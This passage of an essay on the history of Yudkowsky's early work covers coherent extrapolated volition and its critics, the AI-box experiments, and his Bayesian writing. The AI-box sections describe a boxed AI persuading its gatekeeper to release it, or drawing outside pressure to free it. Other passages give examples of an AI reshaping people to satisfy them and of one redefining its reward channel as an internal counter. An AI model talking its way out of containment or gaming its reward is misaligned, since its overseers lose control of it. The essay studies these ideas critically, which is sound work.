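The AI might also confidently produce a terrible answer. For this case Yudkowsky considered a *Last Judge*, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He was not sure this was a good idea, because he thought a good future was certain to contain something that would horrify people today, and a judge could wrongly veto it. An American of 1800 might have been horrified by the America of 2000, and even many abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Yudkowsky left the question of whether the project needed a judge to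 a future theory of Friendly AI.

Programmers could refuse to continue, but they could not adjust the result to their taste: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." After a refusal, they might try a different definition, such as extrapolating an idealised generic human with an initial push toward altruism. Yudkowsky allowed "at least three tries", but thought that needing more than three would show the programmers were incompetent. Choosing among three outcomes would give them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he would have suspected them of searching for a result they liked.

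### Obsolete in two days

The essay opens with Yudkowsky's prediction that it would be out of date by late June, followed by a note that it was out of date after two days. He had realised that he was confusing the *initial dynamic* with a "Nice Place to Live". The initial dynamic is the process that programmers start the AI with, and it may choose its own replacement. A Nice Place to Live is a world in which CEV keeps running and sets a few simple background rules for everyone, much as nature now sets the rule that people age.

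The initial dynamic and the Nice Place to Live need different rules about agreement. People who live under a set of laws may well want those laws to be compromises. But if replacing the initial dynamic also requires compromise, the programmers' first attempt becomes very hard to get rid of. Yudkowsky therefore moved the rules about weighing agreement and about vetoes to the Nice Place to Live, and allowed that a sufficiently strong win might rewrite the initial dynamic completely. He left the old text in to show that he was still working on the problem, and said he might "scrap coherent extrapolated volition entirely in 2005".

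Although the correction is worded jokingly, it weakens the veto rules, which are the essay's main protection for people who are outvoted. After the change, those rules need not apply to the decision with the largest consequences, the choice of what replaces the system.

Yudkowsky made a second clarification on SL4 on 12 June, after Michael Roy Ames, a list member, described collective volition as data that an AI would use to find out what humans want. Yudkowsky replied that an AI whose goal was to satisfy people's wants could succeed by altering people to make them easier to satisfy. He preferred an AI that regarded its own decisions as an approximation of humanity's.

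He also replaced "want" with "decide". Economists describe a consistent agent by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest average score. People do not choose this way, and some of their choices, such as whether to look for the best option or accept one that is good enough, come before any utility function. So Yudkowsky asked, "What would extrapolated humankind decide?" Wanting is a special case of deciding, because under expected utility theory, wants can be deduced from decisions that obey certain rules of consistency. He admitted that he did not know how to define the general case formally.

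### Objections

Yudkowsky feared that SL4 would spend its time arguing about what CEV would choose, which he compared to holding the victory party before the battle. He therefore required anyone who wanted to argue on the list about CEV's output to donate to the Singularity Institute: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. Past donations counted. Pointing out problems was free, but he promised to bill anyone who disguised speculation by adding "which could be a problem if". Problems and speculation are hard to separate, because the most serious objections to CEV are guesses about its output.

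People often asked how the AI would force everyone's wishes to agree, and Yudkowsky answered that it wouldn't. He expected many disagreements to disappear once people knew the facts and thought more clearly. He also argued that hatreds cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other pull in opposite directions, whereas the goodwill of a Gandhi and a Martin Luther King adds up. If reasonable definitions of "want" still produced nothing, he concluded, then humanity did not want anything in the relevant sense and the project should stop. His argument about hatred holds for two groups that hate each other about equally, but if almost everyone despises the same small minority, their hatred adds up as well as love does.

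Yudkowsky raised a similar worry. If only 20% of people grew kinder under extrapolation, the selfish 80% would not vote for their own misery, but they might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or disenfranchise the other 20%. He called this "a real possibility". When a questioner, Christian Rovner, said that it made him uncomfortable, Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people. He said that programmers who wrote in a right that most of extrapolated humanity did not recognise would be taking over the world, and that if he drew up ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's chosen successor to CEV would have a bill of rights, and relied on the Last Judge in case it did not. That left the minority's safety to one person's judgment, although he had just given good reasons to distrust any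 one person's judgment about rights.

Rovner, who decided during the exchange that he was a pure libertarian, would have preferred an AI that followed each person's volition separately. Yudkowsky objected that separate volitions would have no way to change the rules for how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent, whereas a collective process could still vote to give everyone independence. He added that a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated only what was in that mind might produce something no parent would recognise. He would let the majority settle such cases, including whether chimpanzees should have a say. Starting with a collective process does keep more options open, but the majority might not choose to give everyone independence.

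An AI might also be unable to predict people in enough detail without creating conscious copies of them. Yudkowsky thought rough predictions might be enough. For example, the AI could be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on something. But he worried that avoiding conscious simulations might bias the results, especially on the question of which simulations are conscious. He had not settled the problem and told readers to ask him about it again in a year.

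The programmers would still choose where the process began. Yudkowsky acknowledged this: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." To show that the choice could be fair, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a Friendly AI and afraid of making a mistake. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in their position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. They need advice that could rescue him from errors he cannot see, and they should then take it themselves. Yudkowsky thought they would tell him to extrapolate a wiser version of himself and to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Islam.

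This is a good reason for rivals to accept something like CEV before anyone knows the result, but it doesn't help them choose which version to build. Yudkowsky conceded that different satisfactory definitions of volition might lead to different stable end points, and said he didn't mind as long as each was a nice place to live. Rivals who expected to do better under one version than another would care a lot about which one was built.

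### Goertzel's alternative

Goertzel had published his own proposal three months before Yudkowsky's essay. On 2 February, Goertzel (2004) suggested to SL4 in *ethics, joyous growth, etc* that an AI should promote positive experiences and growth, and treated Friendly AI as one ethical system that could serve this principle. Two weeks later, Goertzel (2004) settled on "Voluntary Joyous Growth" in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, under which an AI should maximise happiness, growth and choice. He used "growth" to mean more patterns, and more complex ones.

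Each of the three makes up for a weakness in the others. An AI that maximised happiness alone might turn the universe into one endless, mindless orgasm. If it also maximised growth, it would have a reason to replace people with happier and more productive minds. Choice gives people a say in whether that happens, but the AI must balance it against the other two. When two beings' choices conflict, the AI sides with the one whose choice adds more happiness and growth to the universe, which could easily be a superhuman mind rather than a human. Goertzel himself strongly wanted humanity to survive, but he considered a legacy of voluntary joyous growth more important than whether the human race lasted for millions of years.

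Goertzel doubted that an AI could keep "humaneness", Yudkowsky's earlier word for what people wish they were, through repeated rewrites of itself. He also doubted that anyone could define it, since the result might depend on the algorithm for adding up people's wishes. Most people would probably want to keep their belief in God, which Goertzel thought ethically undesirable. Designers could instead ask what wiser people would wish, but then they would need a standard of wisdom.

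CEV deals with part of this because it asks what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, rather than if they were wiser. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody can ask "what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier". If belief in God is false, people who knew more would presumably give it up. CEV still doesn't answer Goertzel's point about the algorithm, which the al-Qaeda story also leaves unanswered.

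Goertzel saw two practical options, which he called "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother". The first would improve itself freely under his principle, while the second would stay much as it was and stop people from developing dangerous technology. He preferred the Buddha but wanted to experiment with simpler AIs before choosing.

Goertzel returned to CEV on SL4 in August 2005. His *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (Goertzel, 2005) supposed that improved minds settle into one of a few stable outlooks, and that a person's surroundings help determine which. There would then be no special reason to think the most common outlook was right, and a Last Judge who could only approve or reject the result could not fix that. Goertzel suggested that humanity should study the first extrapolator's results, build a second to extrapolate the people who had studied them, and continue until successive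 results agreed. This would keep living people involved, though the results might agree only because people had deferred to the previous one. For much the same reason, Yudkowsky had wanted a CEV not to reveal its reasoning, so that people would work out their own philosophies. Goertzel offered his scheme mainly for amusement, since he thought an accurate extrapolator would be much harder to build than a superhuman AI.

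### Hibbard's critique

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (December 2005), Hibbard called CEV an improvement on the institute's earlier work because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good". But he thought it would have no real effect on the future, because extrapolation would probably fail to converge, and the AI would then shut down. He also thought nothing would stop Google, IBM or the US Defense Department from building a different AI, and that if the institute somehow built its AI first, the government would take over the project.

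This was Hibbard's best point. Yudkowsky had written that if the programmers said no, humanity would be "no worse off than before". But by his own account, humanity was already heading for destruction by somebody else's badly designed AI, so a safe failure would protect people from CEV but not from other threats. Hibbard was also right about the competition, since Google became one of the leading developers and the institute did not.

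Hibbard was also right that the essay gave the AI no values to use before it was intelligent enough to extrapolate anyone's volition. He thought intelligence needed reinforcement learning, which needs something to reward. Some of his other criticisms rest on doubtful readings. Yudkowsky had written that the rules would change "if we scream", and Hibbard took this to mean that the AI would have to recognise screams, which would require the same skill as recognising happy faces. He also accused CEV of assuming a final state for humanity, although Yudkowsky expected people to replace CEV.

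The last objection was to the institute's plan to prove mathematically that an AI's goal would survive as it rewrote itself. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and Hibbard inferred that an AI built on such a system would probably be less capable than a human. That does not follow, because designers need to prove only certain statements. But he was close to a real difficulty, which Yudkowsky's institute worked on in the 2010s. A related theorem makes it hard for an AI to prove that its successor is trustworthy when the successor reasons from the same axioms.

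### Since 2004

Yudkowsky did not abandon CEV in 2005. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he still insisted that an AI should not simply value a collection of things its programmers liked, and called this "the first thing, the last thing, and the middle thing" he said about Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky later stopped recommending CEV for a first attempt. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as the ideal use of a superintelligence if its builders are extremely confident that they can aim it at a complicated target. He recommends that their first AI carry out limited tasks, and suggests they could agree in advance to try CEV next. He also became less willing to accept that humanity might want nothing coherent. If an extrapolation cannot even find that people want to avoid being killed by an AI, he now suspects that the method is flawed.

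In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning about combining volitions, which he credited to Thomas Cederborg. One method, based on a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, has people's representatives bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, one chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other dictator would create heaven, the average value of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. That is slightly worse than having no future, so the 1% could demand everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could not reliably see this problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

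By 2022, Yudkowsky had set a much lower goal. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he no longer asked for an AI that shared exact human values, and that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment."

*Time to Think About ASI Constitutions*, an essay on how to direct a superintelligence, discusses CEV under the heading "Prior Attempts & Their Limitations". LessWrong's reference entry, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, names two main problems with the proposal: such a system would be very hard to build, and human values may not converge.

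## What did the AI-box experiments show, and why did Yudkowsky begin writing about Bayesian reasoning?

People kept suggesting to Yudkowsky that if nobody could tell whether an AI was benevolent, its makers could keep it in sealed hardware, talk to it through a text channel and release it only once it had convinced them. He answered that the weak point would be the person guarding it, since an AI much more intelligent than humans would talk its way out. They usually replied that they could always say no. In 2002 he began testing this by playing the AI in a private chat, with a volunteer as the *Gatekeeper*, who decides whether to let it out.

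Yudkowsky (2002) told the Extropians list about the first two sessions on 6 July in *AI-Box Experiments*, which linked to the original messages on SL4. He was testing whether someone who was sure they would refuse to let the AI out could still be talked into it. If an ordinary human can win as the AI, a far more intelligent mind presumably can too, but if the human loses, the superior mind might still win.

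### The rules

For the first two sessions, the players agreed only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky then drew up a full protocol. He said he had already been following the AI player's half of it voluntarily.

The AI player may lie and may offer or threaten anything within the story, but may not use real money or real threats. The Gatekeeper has to choose freely to let the AI out. Tricking the Gatekeeper into typing the words does not count, and neither does getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

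The Gatekeeper must keep talking until the agreed time is up, but doesn't need a good reason to refuse to let the AI out. The Gatekeeper may answer illogically or drop out of character. If the Gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply "here's a cure for cancer", and both must treat the cure as real, but the Gatekeeper can still refuse. The Gatekeeper also has the final word in any dispute about the rules.

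The only real money at stake is a "handicap", which the AI player pays if the Gatekeeper does not let the AI out. Afterwards the players may reveal only the result, unless both agree to reveal more.

### Five sessions

Nathan Russell played the Gatekeeper in March 2002, with a handicap of $10, and let Yudkowsky out. David McFadzean, who was better known in the community, thought Russell's decision proved nothing and said he could not imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say that would change his own mind. He played in July for $20 and also let Yudkowsky out, after about four hours, though he could have stopped after two.

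People then began offering Yudkowsky much larger sums, such as $5,000 if he could persuade them to let him out. His policy had been to play only against people who seriously proposed boxing an AI and could not imagine being persuaded. The new challengers seemed just curious, but the money tempted him, and he played three of them after checking that they could afford to lose. Carl Shulman let him out, but Russell Wallace and D. Alex did not. Yudkowsky then stopped playing, and wrote in 2008 that he hadn't liked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

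Shulman has since said that he entered the game intending to be indifferent to the money, because he wanted to see how Yudkowsky did it. He doubts that Yudkowsky could have beaten anyone with a real reason to win, and he still supports boxing where it makes sense. The results fit his doubt, although three games are very few. The guard of a real AI would have far more to lose than $5,000, which should make refusing easier. But a real guard who became convinced that the AI was benevolent would also have much to gain by releasing it, while a player who reaches the same conclusion in the story still loses the bet.

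### What a release proves

Most of the objections came up on the Extropians list within three days of the announcement. When a member called Zero Powers asked to read the conversations, Yudkowsky refused. He expected readers to say they would not have been convinced, and he didn't want them to have that comfort. He also joked that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password".

Keeping the argument secret prevents people from dismissing it because it would not have worked on them, but it also prevents them from finding out whether it would work on a trained guard or depended on the situation being a game. They also have to take the players' word that the sessions were honest. Yudkowsky's two defeats are some evidence that they were, because if he had secretly arranged his victories, he would have had little reason to go on playing for thousands of dollars and lose.

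Hal Finney, a cryptographer, was impressed but wondered how committed the Gatekeepers had been. They said they were firm, but he asked what they imagined would happen if they gave in. He suggested that other people question the Gatekeeper in public beforehand and offer reasons for keeping the AI in. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and promised to suggest it next time.

Michael Wiik thought the experiment ridiculous because the AI player might lie, even when promising to follow the rules. Yudkowsky replied that the Gatekeeper is the one who announces a release and decides what breaks the rules, so the AI player cannot cheat without the Gatekeeper's consent. Another member, Colin Hales, objected that an AI able to understand its jailer that well would never be in the box in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to keep proposing sealed laboratories,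 or an AI that went into the box after learning about the world.

Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". Five volunteers cannot show how often people give in. But if Russell and McFadzean meant what they said beforehand, two people who could not imagine being persuaded were persuaded by another human within hours. Being unable to imagine a convincing argument is therefore poor evidence that none exists. Other people have played since. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, one player's own account, shows that Gatekeepers have lost outside Yudkowsky's five sessions, though people are more likely to write about a surprising defeat than a successful refusal.

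The sessions left out a danger that Carl Feynman had described on SL4 in June 2001. In his scenario, a boxed AI never asks to leave, but gives one visitor excellent stock tips and another the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. Soon a billionaire offers five billion dollars for its release and a crowd camps on the lawn. Its keepers might resist every argument and still lose control of it, because so many people outside want its help. In Yudkowsky's protocol, one Gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, so this pressure never arises.

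Researchers can now measure how persuasive AI systems are. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters 64% of the time, excluding ties. The participants had not resolved beforehand to refuse, so persuading them was easier than talking one's way out of a box. Developers now routinely connect their models to the internet, let them run programs and offer them to the public, and keep sealed environments mainly for some training and testing.

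### A willing listener

In *Double Illusion of Transparency*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalled trying to explain Bayesian reasoning on a chat channel in December 2002, five months after McFadzean let him out of the box. Bayesian reasoning uses the mathematics of probability to revise beliefs in the light of evidence. One enthusiastic listener did not follow, so Yudkowsky kept going back to simpler ideas, until he found that the man could not work out how likely a fruit was to be a banana given that it was yellow. The man kept confusing this with how likely a banana was to be yellow. Yudkowsky realised that he had been badly overestimating how much his listeners understood.

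Yudkowsky responded with *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem* (2003), which also circulated as *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning*. In the introduction, he complained that existing online explanations were "too abstract" and said that people find this kind of reasoning very hard to learn even with a tutor. He aimed the essay at an elementary-school level. Yudkowsky (2007) reported in *Explainers shoot high. Aim low!* that undergraduates and professors found it valuable.

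Its opening puzzle is about breast cancer, and Coding Horror's *An Initiate of the Bayesian Conspiracy* later passed it on to programmers. One percent of women aged forty who have routine screening have the disease. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have it and 9.6% of those who do not. If a woman's mammogram is positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

Only about 15% of doctors get this right, and most guess between 70% and 80%. It is easier to see with whole people. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 who do not have cancer, about 950 test positive as well. So there are about 1,030 positive results, and only 80 of them come from women with cancer:

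80 / 1,030 ≈ 7.8%

The doctors' mistake resembles the one about the banana. They know that a woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive result, but they treat this as the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. When the puzzle gives numbers of women instead of percentages, 46% of doctors solve it.

Bayes' theorem is the general form of the calculation. P(A | B) means the probability of A given that B is true:

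P(cancer | positive) = P(positive | cancer) × P(cancer) / P(positive)

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. Before the test, the odds of cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is 80 / 9.6, or about 8.3, times as likely for a woman with cancer as for one without. Multiplying the odds by this number, the *likelihood ratio*, gives 8.3 to 99, which is again a probability of 7.8%. If half the women had cancer, a positive result would mean a probability of 89%.

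Likelihood ratios also clarify some of Yudkowsky's earlier disputes. In his story of the selfish AI, good behavior in training has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Finney's doubt about the AI-box sessions is similar. A release is likely whether clever argument can overcome firm resolve or the Gatekeepers' resolve was never very firm, so it is only weak evidence for one explanation over the other.

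### From tool to law

A listener's confusion prompted Yudkowsky to write an introduction to Bayes' theorem, but it doesn't explain why he cared so much about the theorem. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (5 October 2008), he recalled that in 2001 he had thought of Bayes' rule as a neat tool, one of many techniques that an AI designer might collect. He later came to see probability theory as a law, under which a mind learns from evidence only to the extent that its reasoning approximates Bayes' theorem, however it is built.

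This is a considerable change from his 2002 chapter on general intelligence, which made fun of researchers for seeking one simple principle. The two views are compatible, though. The laws of thermodynamics limit what any engine can do, but an engineer needs to know more than those laws to build one.

Yudkowsky connected the change to a loss of confidence in his own earlier work. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at an AI design he had proposed in 1997 and realised what it would have done. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he traced the break to when he understood the general idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that steers the future toward particular outcomes, as natural selection does without having a mind. He said in the same essay that he was no longer sure in what order these things had happened, or even in which year.

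Another essay, *My Wild and Reckless Youth*, gives his reason for wanting stricter rules of thought. As a young man he had obeyed the ordinary rules of science, which let him believe a bad idea as long as it was testable. He hoped that a discipline with "underlying math", together with psychologists' experiments on how people think, might stop him from merely making "interesting new mistakes". He wrote all these accounts years later, when he was using his own past to teach other people, so they are better evidence of how he came to understand the change than of what caused it.

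### Rewarding honest forecasts

By January 2005 Yudkowsky had written a sequel, *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, for readers who already knew the theorem. He wanted a precise way to distinguish a real explanation from one that only sounds good. He proposed judging an explanation by how much probability it had assigned to the outcome in advance.

This requires a way of scoring predictions. The obvious rule, which scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to the actual outcome, fails because it rewards exaggeration. Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance of rain. If she says 70%, she can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. If she claims to be certain of rain, she can expect 0.70.

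Yudkowsky used the logarithm of the probability instead. With logarithms to base 2, she scores 0 if she called the outcome certain, −1 if she gave it a 50% chance, and minus infinity if she called it impossible. The table shows how she would score if the real chance of rain were 70%.

| Announced chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Average log score | Average under the simple rule |
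|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| **70%** | −0.51 | −1.74 | **−0.88** | 0.58 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −1.10 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | **0.70** |

Honesty is the best policy for any belief, not just 70%. If she believes the chance of rain is p and announces q, her expected score is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

As q rises, the expected score changes at a rate proportional to p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). This rate is positive when q is below p, zero when they are equal, and negative when q is above p, so the expected score is highest when she says what she believes.

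Other scoring rules also reward honesty, including one based on squared errors that meteorologists have used since the 1950s. The advantage of logarithms is that the score for a whole series of predictions is the sum of the individual scores, and the difference between two theories' scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. In the mammogram example, "cancer" gave the positive result a probability of 80% and scores −0.32, while "no cancer" gave it 9.6% and scores −3.38. The difference is 3.06, and 2 to the power of 3.06 is 8.3, the factor by which Bayes' theorem multiplied the odds of cancer.

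The rule also shows what is wrong with a theory that can explain anything. If ten outcomes are possible and a theory gives each of them 10%, it scores −3.32 whatever happens. A theory that puts 91% on one outcome and 1% on each of the others scores −0.14 when it is right and −6.64 when it is wrong. Yudkowsky called a theory *technical* if it concentrates its probability on a few outcomes. A technical theory can still be wrong, but then it scores badly.

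On 21 January, Yudkowsky (2005) told SL4 in *Technical definitions of FAI* that this meant designers of Friendly AI needed an accurate model of their AI that put practically all its probability on outcomes in which the AI stayed Friendly. As an example of the precision he wanted, he cited a mechanical logic device designed by Eric Drexler, with a calculated failure probability of 10^−64. Two years after Goertzel had complained that Yudkowsky offered not even a rough estimate of the danger, Yudkowsky still had none, but he could now describe what a good estimate would require.

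Yudkowsky proposed to define Friendliness as an *invariant*, a property that a self-improving AI could provably keep through every rewrite of itself. He saw straight away that designers might prove a theorem that was true but useless. For instance, an AI might provably maximise its "reward channel" by redefining the channel as a counter inside itself and increasing the number.

Yudkowsky therefore also wanted the AI to examine the whole process that had produced it, including its programmers' fallible thinking, and to report anything a person would call a mistake. He suggested that it might be able to confirm with 90% probability that the invariant matched what the programmers had intended. The remaining 10% chance of a mismatch would be far larger than 10^−64. He was still trying to work out how such a check could be done.
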